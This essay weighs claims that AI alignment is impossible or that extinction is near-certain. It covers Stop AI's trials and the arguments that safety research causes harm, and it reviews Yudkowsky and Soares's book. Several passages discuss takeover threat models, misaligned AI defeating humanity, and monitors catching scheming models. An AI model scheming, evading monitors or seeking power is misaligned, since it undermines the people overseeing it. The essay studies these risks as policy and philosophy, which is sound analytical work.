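The first of the critic's two objections to the argument itself was that failures need not accumulate. Semiconductor factories are full of automated systems, yet they don't keep failing until everyone inside is dead, because people and machines notice errors and correct them. Ellen answered that factories stay tolerable for humans because they depend on human workers and a human-run economy. A self-maintaining AGI would depend on neither, so only its control system would protect people from its side effects. This answer explains well why factories are a poor comparison, but it shows only that one safeguard would disappear, not that the control system must fail.

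The critic's second objection was that respected scientists have often got evolutionary arguments wrong. Designers or institutions might also change which systems thrive, so the critic did not see how anyone could reach 99 percent confidence this way. Ellen agreed that such arguments need extra care and suggested ways to make this one more comprehensive. But a more detailed argument does not justify near-certainty unless someone can also rule out these interventions by designers or institutions. Better writing would not have helped Stop AI on this point, because the critic had the stronger case.

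### Necessity in court

California's standard jury instruction on the necessity defense requires that the defendant acted in an emergency to prevent significant harm, had no adequate legal alternative, and did not substantially contribute to the emergency. The act must not have created a greater danger than the one it avoided, and the defendant must have reasonably believed it was necessary.

A 10 percent chance of extinction is surely significant enough, though a 99 percent chance would make the harm look larger. The conditions that are harder to meet are the emergency and the lack of a legal alternative. An argument that machines will kill everyone at some unknown time is a weak basis for claiming an emergency, and Ellen himself thought it made no sense to expect AGI within a year. He wrote that the defence rested on OpenAI's existing harms, and that his colleagues would testify about imminent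 harms as well as extinction. Elsewhere he listed job losses, deepfakes and the use of personal data for training.

In public, the activists more often said that extinction was possible than that it was certain. In a notice for a trial planned for January 2025, Stop AI justified its first blockades by saying that OpenAI was building something that "could kill everyone". In KQED's *OpenAI Critic Arrested for SF Protest Ahead of Activist Group's Criminal Trial*, co-founder Sam Kirchner makes the burden-of-proof claim, saying that OpenAI has no proof its technology "will stay safe forever". Wynd Kaufmyn, who had taught at City College of San Francisco for about 40 years, spoke of "a credible risk" of extinction within one to three years. Members often cited the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of 20 percent.

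Kaufmyn was the first member to stand trial in San Francisco. On Saturday, 22 February 2025, she and others had sat in front of OpenAI's headquarters after protesters chained the doors shut. The offices were closed that day, KQED reports. Police told the protesters they could continue if they moved a few feet to the public sidewalk, according to the SF District Attorney's *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering with Business After Chaining Doors*. That offer made it harder to argue that she had no legal way to protest. She could reply that protesting on a sidewalk would not stop OpenAI, but chaining the doors of a closed office did not stop it either.

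Before the trial, Kaufmyn's lawyer planned to argue necessity and had subpoenaed OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to testify about the danger. A court quashed the subpoena, according to Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ*. But Stuart Russell, a well-known AI researcher at Berkeley, did testify as an expert witness. In June 2026 the jury found Kaufmyn guilty on all four counts, including trespass and unlawful assembly. Her lawyer said the judge then dismissed the business interference count on First Amendment grounds. The judge sentenced Kaufmyn to 14 days in jail, of which she expected to serve seven.

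Kaufmyn said that the verdict made her "disappointed in humans". The Israeli news site ynet reports in *הראשונה בעולם": בת 69 מחתה נגד בינה מלאכותית* (2026) that the jury was not persuaded that her fear justified breaking the law. The District Attorney described the verdict as a rejection of protesters who endanger public safety. The verdict is weak evidence of what the jurors thought of AI, since they could have believed everything Russell told them and still convicted her of trespass.

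An acquittal would have achieved less than Stop AI hoped. Its press release suggested that members might then block AI offices and data centres as much as they liked. A former appellate law clerk replied to Ellen that one trial court's acquittal generally doesn't bind later courts, and police could still remove the protesters and OpenAI could still sue them. Higher courts had not been encouraging either. Duane Morris' *California Court of Appeal Rejects "Necessity Defense" in Animal Rights Trespass Case* describes an activist who had consulted a law professor and a former prosecutor before he acted. The court rejected his necessity defence but held that, on the charges requiring specific intent, he should have been allowed to argue that he had sincerely believed the law was on his side. That defence depends on what a defendant believed about the law, so a stronger claim about AI would not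 help it.

### Sacrifice and violence

Stop AI's members have made real sacrifices. Guido Reichstadter left his two teenage children in Miami to join the campaign, and in 2025 he went on hunger strike for 30 days outside Anthropic's offices. UnHerd's *Inside the AI resistance* (2026) recounts that in 2022 he also fasted for two weeks over climate change and then spent 28 hours on top of a bridge in Washington to protest against the Supreme Court's abortion ruling. Kaufmyn had protested for decades, against nuclear weapons among other things. Both were willing to suffer for a cause before they joined this one, so the claim of near-certain extinction is not needed to explain their sacrifices.

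The sacrifices did not attract many followers either. About 20 people came to the press conference before Kaufmyn's trial, and Gazetteer SF was the only news outlet there. Her jail sentence brought much wider coverage. Democracy Now!'s *AI Superintelligence Is Not a Tool, It's an Adversary Threatening Humanity* broadcast her voice from the county jail. She said that AI "may kill all of us" but spent more time on surveillance, jobs and suicides.

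Kirchner, one of Stop AI's founders, missed a court hearing on 21 November 2025, and the judge issued a warrant for his arrest. On the same day OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices after threats that the authorities believed came from him. *OpenAI locks down San Francisco offices* quotes an internal message saying that an activist had expressed interest in "causing physical harm to OpenAI employees". In a post the next day, Stop AI accused Kirchner of assaulting a fellow member and said his statements made the group fear he might get a weapon. Kirchner announced that he was no longer part of Stop AI and then disappeared. His former colleagues had still not seen him when Kaufmyn's trial began in 2026.

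These are allegations, and the warrant was for the missed hearing. Neither KQED nor Gazetteer SF traces Kirchner's alleged conduct to the 99 percent figure. Reichstadter and Kaufmyn shared his fears and remained nonviolent, so the belief alone cannot explain his alleged conduct, though it could have contributed. Someone who is sure that everyone will die unless AI is stopped may feel that ordinary limits no longer apply, and can no longer hope that things will turn out well anyway. But someone who weighs violence against the lives it might save could reach the same conclusion from a 20 percent risk. A firm rule against violence, or the judgement that violence would fail, protects against it in both cases.

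In April 2026 someone tried to firebomb Altman's home, and police arrested a 20-year-old man. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues that such an attack may have been foreseeable, because people worried about extinction raised the alarm before building a broad coalition that could turn fear and anger into political action. On this view, the warning's certainty is less of a problem than how little it gives frightened people to do.

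PauseAI, a slightly older protest group, makes a more modest demand: a pause in training the most powerful general AI systems until developers know how to build them safely and keep them under democratic control. This demand rests on the unreadiness claim. Transformer sees a drawback in such caution, and says that hedged demands, such as asking chief executives to pause if everyone else does, "can only rally so many people". Comparing the two groups cannot settle whether that is true, because they differ in tactics as much as in what they claim. Despite PauseAI's milder position, *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026), published after the attack on Altman's home, introduced the groups together in its headline as "the anti-AI groups facing questions".

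## The argument that AI safety research is useless or harmful

Stop AI protested against companies, but some people who think alignment is impossible also blame the researchers trying to achieve it. The philosopher Tamlyn Hunt published an opinion essay in Scientific American, *AI Safety Research Only Enables the Dangers of Runaway Superintelligence*, soon after OpenAI's leadership crisis of November 2023. Hunt reads Yampolskiy's 2022 paper as showing that the control problem has no solution. He concludes that efforts to make AI safer, from executive orders to industry standards, amount to "enabling irresponsible development", and he calls for a worldwide pause on new frontier models.

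Most of his steps do not need alignment to be impossible:

| Step in Hunt's argument | Does it need the impossibility claim? |
|---|---|
| The control problem has no solution | Yes, this is the claim itself |
| Any safety method will work only with some probability | No, it is enough that nobody can give guarantees |
| Superintelligence will arrive almost overnight and exploit any gap, so a merely probable solution is unacceptable | No, but it needs a forecast of very fast progress |
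| Safety work encourages the belief that someone will have a solution in time, so companies keep building | No, but it needs evidence about how people react to safety work |
| The solution will never come | Yes, since the unreadiness claim implies only that it may come too late |
| Development should pause | No |

Hunt begins by saying that there is no solution, but he goes on to argue that there is no perfect one. When he put this standard to Jan Leike, who led AI safety work at OpenAI, Leike objected that solutions in the real world are only good enough or not good enough. Hunt then asked what would happen if superintelligence arrived suddenly, before anyone had a strong solution, and Leike replied that Hunt already knew the answer. Leike seems to have accepted that the danger would be grave if the problem were still unsolved, which is all Hunt needs to argue for a pause.

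Hunt gives no evidence that safety work keeps companies building AI, but the claim is plausible and could be true even if alignment is possible. A company that sells AI by promising safety measures it hasn't developed is misleading its customers, whether those measures are impossible or just late.

The title's claim that safety research "only" enables danger requires that the research have no significant benefit. Yampolskiy told Hunt that it might raise the chance of aligned AI from 1 percent to 2 percent. Hunt thought it was more like one in a trillion to two in a trillion. With 8 billion lives at stake, Yampolskiy's extra percentage point would save 80 million people on average, while Hunt's extra trillionth would save less than a hundredth of a person. Hunt's case against the research depends on which estimate is closer to the truth, but he gives no basis for either.

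### The doomed climber

In *AI Safety* (2024), the philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne make a more careful argument that safety measures can do harm. They imagine a rock climber, four feet up and certain to fall, who asks for chalk to improve her grip. It would be wrong to give it to her, because the chalk won't prevent the fall but will let her climb higher first, so that she dies instead of breaking a few bones.

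Their argument about AI has four premises:

1. A safety failure is certain to happen. They suggest counting as a failure any event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect things to go.
3. Safety measures raise the level of power we should expect AI to have reached by then.
4. We should not do something if we expect it to make things worse.

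None of these premises is that alignment is impossible. A technology could be aligned almost all the time and still have one failure of this size. Cappelen and colleagues even doubt that an AI catastrophe is inevitable, since a superintelligence might ignore us as we ignore ants. They also exempt most ordinary precautions from the argument, because sterilising a scalpel, for example, doesn't make later scalpels more dangerous.

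Cappelen and colleagues argue against the optimistic view that safety could improve faster than the danger grows. They say that safety depends on fallible people and devices, and that each step closer to perfection is harder than the last, whereas causing damage takes no precision. They also think that using AI for defence would not be enough, because even if defence and attack stayed evenly matched on average, attack would sometimes be ahead, and one such lapse could be catastrophic.

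These are decent reasons to expect some failure eventually, but the argument's bigger weakness is that it concentrates on the first failure. An industry may carry on after an accident, unlike a climber with a broken leg. Suppose that without safety work, an AI accident kills 10,000 people. With probability $q$, this leads governments to halt development. Otherwise, a second accident kills 10 million. Safety work prevents the first accident and has probability $r$ of preventing the second. Expected deaths are $10{,}000 + (1-q) \times 10{,}000{,}000$ without safety work and $(1-r) \times 10{,}000{,}000$ with it, so safety work reduces expected deaths if $r > q - 0.001$.

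If the large accident is certain once the small one has been avoided, $r$ is zero, and even a 1 percent chance that a small accident leads to a halt is enough to make safety work harmful. But if small accidents never lead to a halt, withholding safety work only adds 10,000 deaths. Cappelen and colleagues accept a version of this point. They say that if a terrorist is going to destroy a town and a city whatever anyone does, we should still save the village he plans to attack first. They doubt that AI is like this, because an early disaster might make a later one less likely. Whether it would is a political question that we can't answer from the story of the climber.

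A LessWrong commenter on Cappelen and colleagues also objected that the main safety measure people like Yudkowsky propose is a halt. Telling the climber to come down is also a safety measure, and it shortens her fall. So the argument applies only to measures that help development continue. Cappelen and colleagues mention a ban on some AI research as a possible consequence.

Two of the three philosophers later wrote *AI Survival Stories* with a new co-author (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2025). They treat alignment as one of four ways humanity might survive, alongside a scientific barrier to powerful AI, a ban, and oversight that reliably catches dangerous systems. They say people who hope for a ban should use AI accidents to win one, while people who rely on oversight should try very hard to prevent accidents. In *Defending Alignment*, Svarc (2025) replies that they never establish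 that very powerful AI would come into destructive conflict with humanity.

Citing a past accident to argue for a ban is ordinary politics, but opposing safety work so that an accident will happen is very different. A campaigner who seemed to be doing that would be easy for opponents to attack.

### Alignment that succeeds

Hunt thinks alignment research is dangerous because it will fail, but Michael Nielsen of the Astera Institute, in *ASI existential risk* (2025), thinks much of it is dangerous even if it succeeds. He argues that superintelligence is dangerous mainly because of the power it confers, whether people or machines wield it. It could help someone discover what he calls a recipe for ruin, a cheap technology that could kill most of humanity, such as an engineered virus. An aligned system might refuse to help, but others could build or modify a system that wouldn't. Nielsen cites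 work by the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who found that a few hundred dollars of extra training made an openly available model far more helpful for producing pandemic agents.

Nielsen's other main premise is that alignment makes AI easier to sell. His example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains a model towards answers people rate highly. Paul Christiano, who worries about AI risk, began developing it in the mid-2010s. It made ChatGPT much politer than earlier chatbots, and ChatGPT's success helped start a race towards superintelligence. Nielsen concludes that alignment work reduces some risks but brings dangerous capabilities closer, before governments and other institutions are ready for them.

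The best reply comes from a dispute over a similar argument, Inchul Yum's claim that progress on alignment makes the world less safe because it makes AI easier for malicious people to use. In *Is Alignment Unsafe?*, Kirk-Giannini answers that Yum should compare the world with alignment research to the world without it, and count only the differences. AI surveillance, for instance, would probably arrive in both. The comparison must also include the catastrophe that alignment is meant to prevent, loss of control over AI. Alignment research does harm on balance only if it adds more danger from misuse than it removes from loss of control.

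Nielsen can partly meet this challenge, because he says alignment makes a difference by speeding up development. But he doesn't estimate by how much, or how much the research reduces the risk of losing control. One chatbot is also weak evidence about the whole field, and a little later another method might have made chatbots polite enough to sell. The alignment researcher Steve Byrnes also objected that if a single AI ends up dominating the world, its alignment matters enormously. Nielsen accepts that alignment would then be a goal, but says that companies will pay for it anyway, so one more researcher does more good working on governance or a pause.

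Wei Dai makes a narrower argument in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025). Some safety problems are obvious to company leaders and policymakers, who are unlikely to allow deployment while those problems remain unsolved. Others are hidden, and leaders may deploy a system without noticing them. Solving the obvious problems therefore brings deployment forward and leaves less time to solve the hidden ones. The argument assumes that leaders would wait, which competition may prevent. If they do wait, some safety research is harmful even when every problem is solvable, and the most useful work is to make hidden problems visible.

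### From impossible to pointless

Safety research can still be useful even if nobody can ever align a superintelligence. Yampolskiy himself says so in his 2020 paper, where he compares his results to the incompleteness theorems in mathematics. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that any consistent set of axioms leaves some questions about numbers undecided if it covers basic arithmetic and a machine could list it. Mathematicians kept working, and Yampolskiy says safety researchers should too. He wants more people and funding for the field, because "we can make AI safer in proportion to our efforts".

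This is hard to reconcile with an earlier passage of the same paper, where he writes that for existential risks "there is no such thing as partial safety". If that were true, extra effort would achieve nothing until safety was perfect, and he thinks it never will be. His later view is more sensible. If the yearly risk is again a constant $h$, the average wait for a catastrophe is $1/h$ years. Research that cuts $h$ from 1 percent to 0.5 percent lengthens that wait from 100 years to 200. The catastrophe still happens eventually, but several more generations live before it does.

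Such gains would be small if the first superintelligence killed everyone within days, as Hunt seems to fear. But even he did not always think safety research was useless. A few months before the Scientific American essay, he and Yampolskiy published *Building Superintelligence Is Riskier Than Russian Roulette* (2023) in Nautilus. OpenAI had just promised at least 20 percent of its computing power to solving alignment within four years. Hunt and Yampolskiy said this was impossible, but they would have supported OpenAI if it had stopped building more powerful models and spent all its computing power on aligning AIs with limited capabilities. Hunt was also working on a way to bias AI towards better outcomes, which is a kind of safety research.

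At least four kinds of safety work would keep their value under a ban on superintelligence:

- **Measuring dangerous behaviour.** Regulators would have to decide which systems the ban covers, and Yampolskiy calls for clear boundaries between controllable and uncontrollable systems. A conditional ban also needs a test for when to lift it.
- **Making existing systems safer.** A ban on superintelligence would leave today's models in use, along with the narrow systems that Yampolskiy would like to see in its place.
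- **Verifying compliance.** Each country would want to know that its rivals were not secretly training a forbidden system, and somebody has to develop ways for inspectors to check.
- **Studying the limits themselves.** In the summary by von Wendt and Ellen, Yampolskiy invites researchers to take known impossibility theorems one at a time and work out whether they apply to AI. According to a commenter on *What would we do if alignment were futile?*, he has also said that a proof that alignment is impossible would be highly valuable.

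A ban would also weaken the arguments that safety research does harm. Hunt, Nielsen and Dai worry that companies will use the research to build or release more powerful systems sooner, and an enforced ban would stop them. A claimed breakthrough in alignment could still reduce support for the ban. But campaigners for a halt have little reason to say that safety research would be useless during one.

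### Telling researchers that their work is futile

Safety researchers are natural allies for a campaign to halt AI, because they already take the danger seriously and can explain it to legislators. The "Pacing the Frontier" statement showed that many people inside the AI companies are willing to speak up. A campaigner who tells safety researchers that their work is worthless or endangers everyone may lose their help.

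The only direct evidence of this drawback is a few remarks. Nielsen wrote that many people working on alignment at OpenAI and Anthropic have probably made human extinction, or something similarly bad, more likely, though he hoped "desperately" that he was wrong. He reported surprising resistance to his argument from people who see alignment as the main goal, and said that readers often took him to mean that nobody should align AI. But one commenter on work by Cappelen and colleagues, who had also proposed alignment methods, admitted that the same criticism applied to those methods and called it an excellent point. So researchers can accept an argument that their work may do harm, at least when its premises are explicit.

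Claiming that alignment is futile can also do harm if the claim is false. *What would we do if alignment were futile?*, a post from before ChatGPT that its author no longer endorses, supposes that current alignment research is nowhere near success. It recommends slowing AI down and spending twenty times as much on the research. On its rough guess that progress grows with the square root of spending, five years of research would then achieve as much as about 22 years at the original budget. But the post also warns that "crying wolf does a lot of harm", and its author later added that a false belief in doom could misdirect money and make innocent researchers' lives worse. One commenter who shared Yudkowsky's pessimism worried that others were going further than Yudkowsky had, by seeing the situation as totally hopeless rather than very dire. A researcher who comes to see it as hopeless may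 quit the field without joining a campaign to halt AI.

The contrary view is that campaigners should be willing to offend some of these researchers, because their work makes AI companies look responsible. Cappelen and colleagues note that AI that seems safe will attract more funding. Nielsen says that as AI companies grow, their spending comes to dominate safety research, and people mistake that dominance for importance. Staff at the big companies have told him that only insiders can contribute meaningfully to safety. A company can also cite its researchers' results in a safety case, a written argument that a system is safe enough to use. None of this shows how much legitimacy the research gives the companies, but they would gain it even if alignment were possible.

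A discussion of *Legible vs Illegible AI Safety Problems* applies the two views to a single career decision. Dai felt "inexplicably bad" when he heard that the philosopher Joe Carlsmith was joining Anthropic to work on alignment, and he thinks his argument came from trying to work out why. A commenter replied that somebody inside the company could make hidden problems visible to its staff. Nielsen suggests that researchers ask whether their work makes AI companies more powerful or strengthens governance and defences elsewhere. A campaigner can ask an alignment researcher that question without claiming that alignment is impossible, and the researcher can act on the answer while staying in the field.

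## If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: solvable in principle, fatal with present methods

The best-known campaigners for a halt are Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, and Nate Soares, its president. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they base their case on today's methods and knowledge. Unlike Yampolskiy and Hunt, they do not say that alignment is impossible. They want an international treaty under which governments would monitor most high-performance AI chips and shut down all research that could lead to superintelligence.

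Yudkowsky and Soares's title sounds as absolute as anything Yampolskiy has written, but it leaves out two conditions. The book's full claim is that everyone on Earth will die if anyone builds a superintelligence "using anything remotely like current techniques" and with anything like the present understanding of AI. They insist that this is not hyperbole. They also write that "the situation is not hopeless", because nobody has built such a machine yet and people can still prevent it.

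MIRI takes the same position as an institution. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) combines the unreadiness claim with a forecast of near-certain human extinction if researchers build superintelligence with "anything like the field's current technical understanding or methods".

### Hard, but not impossible

In MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, a long list of reasons for pessimism that he first posted in June 2022, Yudkowsky writes that "none of this is about anything being impossible in principle". He thinks people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future with all the simple ideas that actually work.

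His example of such an idea comes from the history of neural networks. To train a network, engineers pass a correction signal back through its layers. For decades most networks used the sigmoid function, which multiplies that signal by at most a quarter at each layer. Ignoring the effect of the network's weights, less than a millionth of the signal remains after ten layers. The sigmoid's later replacement, $\max(x, 0)$, is simpler and passes the signal on at full strength whenever $x$ is positive. Yudkowsky thinks alignment has solutions like this that we do not know yet.

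Yudkowsky also sets a very low standard for success. Yampolskiy requires 100 percent certainty of safety, but Yudkowsky would accept a powerful system that did something hugely useful with a less than 50 percent chance of killing more than a billion people. Objections to Yampolskiy's theorems therefore do little to weaken Yudkowsky's argument, because he isn't asking for a guarantee that mathematics might rule out. But no theorem supports him either. His claim is a forecast about what engineers will manage to do, so it needs evidence about engineers and AI.

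Yudkowsky argued against the impossibility claim long before he had a large audience. In a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Yudkowsky (2008) responded to people who told him that friendly AI was impossible because a powerful AI could rewrite its own code and break any constraint. He replied that being able to change your goals doesn't give you a reason to. For example, he would not knowingly take a pill that made him enjoy murder, because he doesn't want people to die. He called it "disrespectful to human ingenuity" to declare a challenge unsolvable without looking at it closely. Even then, he thought the most likely outcome was that the problem was solvable but nobody would solve it in time.

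Yampolskiy quotes this warning and says Yudkowsky is right to insist on detailed study first, but then reaches the opposite conclusion. His paper's epigraphs include a remark he attributes to a "young Eliezer Yudkowsky": "You can't prove an AI correct. It's impossible!"

Yudkowsky gives little support for his view that alignment is solvable in principle. *What do you mean with ‘alignment is solvable in principle’?*, a post on LessWrong, complains that researchers usually assert this in one confident sentence, sometimes with a loose analogy. The textbook from the future is such an analogy, since it assumes there is a solution to put in the textbook. Yudkowsky does offer an example in the 2008 chapter, where he points out that some human minds are nice. This shows that a mind can be kind, but not that a superintelligence can be, or that it would stay kind while it rewrote itself. His case for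 a halt doesn't need this premise, though, and would be stronger if alignment were impossible.

### Why they want a halt anyway

Yudkowsky and Soares say that nobody understands the systems that companies are building. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025), a review for the legal and security site Lawfare, explains their phrase "grown, not crafted". Engineers arrange billions of numbers in a network and let an algorithm adjust them until the network performs well. They can't predict its behaviour from the finished numbers, much as parents can't predict a child's character from its DNA. Training also rewards behaviour without determining the goals behind it. Evolution, for example, favoured people who survived and reproduced, but people ended up craving ice cream and Doritos. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence's goals to end up at least that far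 from what its makers intended.

Engineers often begin with a poor understanding and learn from their failures. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky argues that they won't have that chance with AI, because the first serious failure with a system that can kill everyone will be the last. *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (Yudkowsky, 2026) develops the point with examples, including Viking 1, a lander that NASA sent to Mars in the 1970s. Its engineers knew that they could not repair it in person, so they designed it to accept software updates by radio. In 1982, an update meant to protect its battery accidentally overwrote the software that pointed its antenna, and the lander could no longer receive a fix.

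Yudkowsky accepts that people can learn from weaker AIs, and he is angry with critics who say he denies it. He objects that those lessons come from systems that could not have killed large numbers of people. Lending someone ten dollars is a poor test of whether you can trust them with a billion, because a thief would repay the ten dollars to get the billion.

Time is the other constraint. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky says that about two years after the leading developer can destroy the world, five others will be able to as well. If one careful company stops, the danger from the others remains. He writes that even an agreement among all the powerful developers only postpones the deadline unless both hardware and software progress stop worldwide. In 2022 he seemed to regard such a halt as out of reach, but by 2025 he and Soares were demanding it.

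Yudkowsky says that people could solve alignment with a hundred years and unlimited attempts. A treaty halting AI could give researchers the time, but they would still get only one try. According to a footnote in MIRI's 2024 strategy update, he and Soares think that humanity should not attempt alignment at its current level of intelligence. They would use the time to enhance human intelligence first, perhaps by uploading minds to computers, and leave alignment to the smarter people who result.

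This is not much more encouraging for today's alignment researchers than the claim that alignment is impossible. Soares and Yudkowsky think that somebody could solve the problem, but probably nobody now working on it. MIRI has shifted its priority from alignment research to policy, communications and AI governance research. A legislator who promises to lift a ban when researchers solve alignment may not realise that Soares and Yudkowsky expect this to require better researchers first.

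The weakest point in Yudkowsky and Soares's argument is the step from safe experiments to the dangerous system. Readers of *Irretrievability* brought up earlier writing by Paul Christiano and Joe Carlsmith, who accept that there may be a first critical try but expect researchers to learn a lot before it. One reader described this as a quantitative disagreement about how much of what works on weaker systems will carry over, and thought Yudkowsky's historical examples couldn't settle it. Kraus objects that Yudkowsky and Soares don't make clear why they expect such a clean break between AIs weak enough to study and AIs strong enough to kill everyone. If abilities grow gradually, engineers might adapt their methods a little with each new model. Having only one try is also frightening only if the task is hard. Another commenter noted that Germany had only one try at invading France in 1940, and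 it succeeded.

These are good reasons to doubt that doom is nearly certain, but they do little to defend the companies. A critic who thinks methods tested on weaker systems have a 90 percent chance of working on the first superintelligence is still accepting a 10 percent chance of catastrophe. If the loss would be far larger than the gain, that critic should also want development to wait.

### A talk at Harvard

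*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) measured how one audience responded to this case. About 180 people came to a public book talk at Harvard on 11 March 2026. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes, talked with Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, for 35 minutes, and then took audience questions. Kestin raised counterarguments, including that language models may be easier to align because they learn from human writing.

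Attendees could take the same anonymous survey before and after the event, and Kestin and Soares matched the responses of 89 people who took it both times. The main question was how likely AI is to cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment if companies proceed largely unimpeded. People chose one of seven ranges, and the averages use the midpoint of each range.

The mean estimate rose from 50.5 percent to 56.9 percent. Twenty-nine people moved up, six moved down and 54 didn't change their answer. A result this lopsided would be very rare if moves in both directions were equally likely (p < 0.001). People also became slightly more confident in their estimates. The share who agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority rose from 93 to 96 percent, and the share who agreed strongly rose from 73 to 85 percent.

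The less people had known about the subject, the more they tended to move:

| Familiarity before the event | People | Moved up | Moved down | Mean change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert, by their own description | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

One more person had heard nothing about the arguments. The experts' result is only weak evidence that the case fails with people who know the field, because it rests on two people. If experts were equally likely to raise or lower their estimates, two who changed them would both lower them a quarter of the time (p = 0.25). Kestin and Soares suggest that experts may have been better placed to engage with the questions Kestin raised. In that case, the counterarguments may have lowered their estimates, rather than anything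 Soares said.

The audience was far from typical. In 2023 more than 1,300 AI researchers answered almost the same question, without the words about unimpeded development, and their mean answer was 16.2 percent and their median 5 percent. People who choose to attend a talk on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* are probably more inclined than most to believe its argument. Some may also have answered to please the speaker, who co-authored the study. There was no control group, so nobody knows how much their answers would have changed after a different talk on AI risk. Kestin and Soares also did not survey the audience again weeks later to see whether the change lasted.

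Even with a perfect sample, the study could not show whether Soares's claim works better than Yampolskiy's, because nobody in the audience heard a talk arguing that alignment is impossible. The survey also had no question about support for a halt. The average listener already put the risk at about 50 percent before the talk, five times the level that Scher and colleagues at MIRI call unacceptable, so six more points added little to the reasons for stopping. Soares seems to have moved many newcomers toward his view, but the audience still left far short of the near-certainty in the book's title.

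### The charge of overconfidence

Many critics objected to how sure Yudkowsky and Soares are. Kraus reports that Yudkowsky once told Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, that Roose had a 99.5 percent chance of being killed by AI. Kraus calls such confidence premature because the risk depends on three open questions: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI could defeat humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds a superhuman system.

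Suppose that extinction requires alignment to fail, the AI to win, and nothing to prevent either beforehand. If each of these has a 90 percent chance, given the ones before it, the chance of extinction is $0.9^3$, or about 73 percent. To reach 99.5 percent, each would need a probability of about 99.8 percent. Yudkowsky and Soares have replies on all three points, but few readers will finish their book 99.8 percent sure of any one point. A 73 percent chance of extinction would be more than enough reason for a treaty.

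Kraus questions each step, arguing that cheap AI models could watch more powerful ones for signs of scheming and that AI could help with alignment research before it becomes dangerous. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that an AI able to solve alignment would itself be too dangerous to trust, and that people can't tell which proposed solutions are right. Kraus also finds parts of their extinction story implausible. In it, an AI called Sable can solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous math problem, yet its makers do no real safety testing.

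Some of the book's critics share its worry. In *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*, a critic who considers an AI takeover plausible rejects Yudkowsky's estimate of more than 98 percent and worries that MIRI's "overconfidence has reduced the credibility of the issue". Sympathetic readers responded to Yampolskiy and Stop AI in much the same way. The loss of credibility is one person's impression, and nobody has measured how much trust the book gained or lost.

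Others were more hostile. Chilson (2026), in the Reason article *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, says that the book's extraordinary claim requires extraordinary evidence, which he thinks it lacks. He also says Yudkowsky and Soares believe that AI research will "inevitably" produce superintelligent machines that will "inevitably" kill everyone. They wrote the book to persuade people to prevent this, so they don't think it is inevitable. But a reader could easily get that impression from the title, and limiting their claim to current techniques and understanding did not prevent the misreading.

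Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, object that nothing could prove the book wrong. They run Mechanize, a company that wants to automate work with AI, so they have a commercial interest in the dispute, but their objection has some merit. If every safe test is by definition a test of a system too weak to matter, no good result can count against Yudkowsky and Soares. This makes the two harder to refute, but it also makes them look evasive. They could reduce the problem by saying in advance which results would change their minds, such as methods developed on one generation of models continuing to work on much more capable ones.

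A safe superintelligence built by entirely new methods would refute Yampolskiy but not Yudkowsky and Soares. They would be wrong only if somebody built a superintelligence with methods like today's and people survived. Their claim is therefore easier to defend, but companies can easily reply that their techniques are no longer remotely like those of 2025. Yudkowsky's old forecasts are also a liability. Truthdig's *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics* cites his prediction from the early 2000s that his own team would build a superintelligence, "probably around 2008 or 2010".

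A bold claim can also have advantages. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* opens by setting aside the usual concerns of a book review, on the grounds that the only question that matters is whether the claim is correct. Some readers also support precautions without accepting the forecast. Jack Shanahan, a retired general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, doubts in his endorsement that current AI development will lead to extinction but says that the proposals for "global guardrails" deserve serious consideration. Publishers choose their endorsements, so this shows only that such readers exist.

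### Saying what one believes

MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025) contains Soares's answer to people who would like him to sound less certain. He writes that more people should say what they actually believe about the danger, "loudly and often", even if they work in AI policy. He thinks listeners notice when a speaker is ashamed of an opinion and take it less seriously, and that they are more likely to treat the danger as an obvious and serious threat if the speaker does. One reader agreed about the shame but thought it a mistake to treat a belief as obvious when the audience doesn't find it obvious.

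This is also the institute's policy. In its 2024 strategy update, MIRI describes candid communication as a good default and a way to bring unfamiliar ideas into political debate. In its communications strategy from the same year, MIRI states its objective as "Shut it down" and contrasts this with the compromises policymakers usually make. Yudkowsky believes plain speech works on politicians. He says members of Congress, their staff and national security professionals often understand at once that humanity gets only one try, while people at AI companies tend to misunderstand this. He may be right, but he is judging his own conversations, and polite staffers may seem to agree more than they do.

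If campaigners should say only what they believe, evidence about persuasion can't settle their choice of message. Yudkowsky and Soares could not honestly adopt the impossibility claim even if an experiment showed that it won more support. Someone who puts the risk at 15 percent could not honestly repeat the title of their book either. Yampolskiy has more freedom, because his belief that control is impossible implies that nobody can do it now. He can truthfully tell a senator that no one knows how to control a superintelligence, but he would mislead her if he let her think he expected a solution.

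Soares can be honest and still choose what to say first. He could begin with how little anyone understands about these systems, which many of his critics accept, and give his probability when someone asks for it. But he could not truthfully give a lower number to please his critics. A campaigner who spoke of "some risk" in public and near-certain extinction in private might lose much trust if the private remarks came out. Sincerity doesn't make an estimate accurate, though, and Yudkowsky's sincerity won't reassure a listener who thinks 99.5 percent is absurd.

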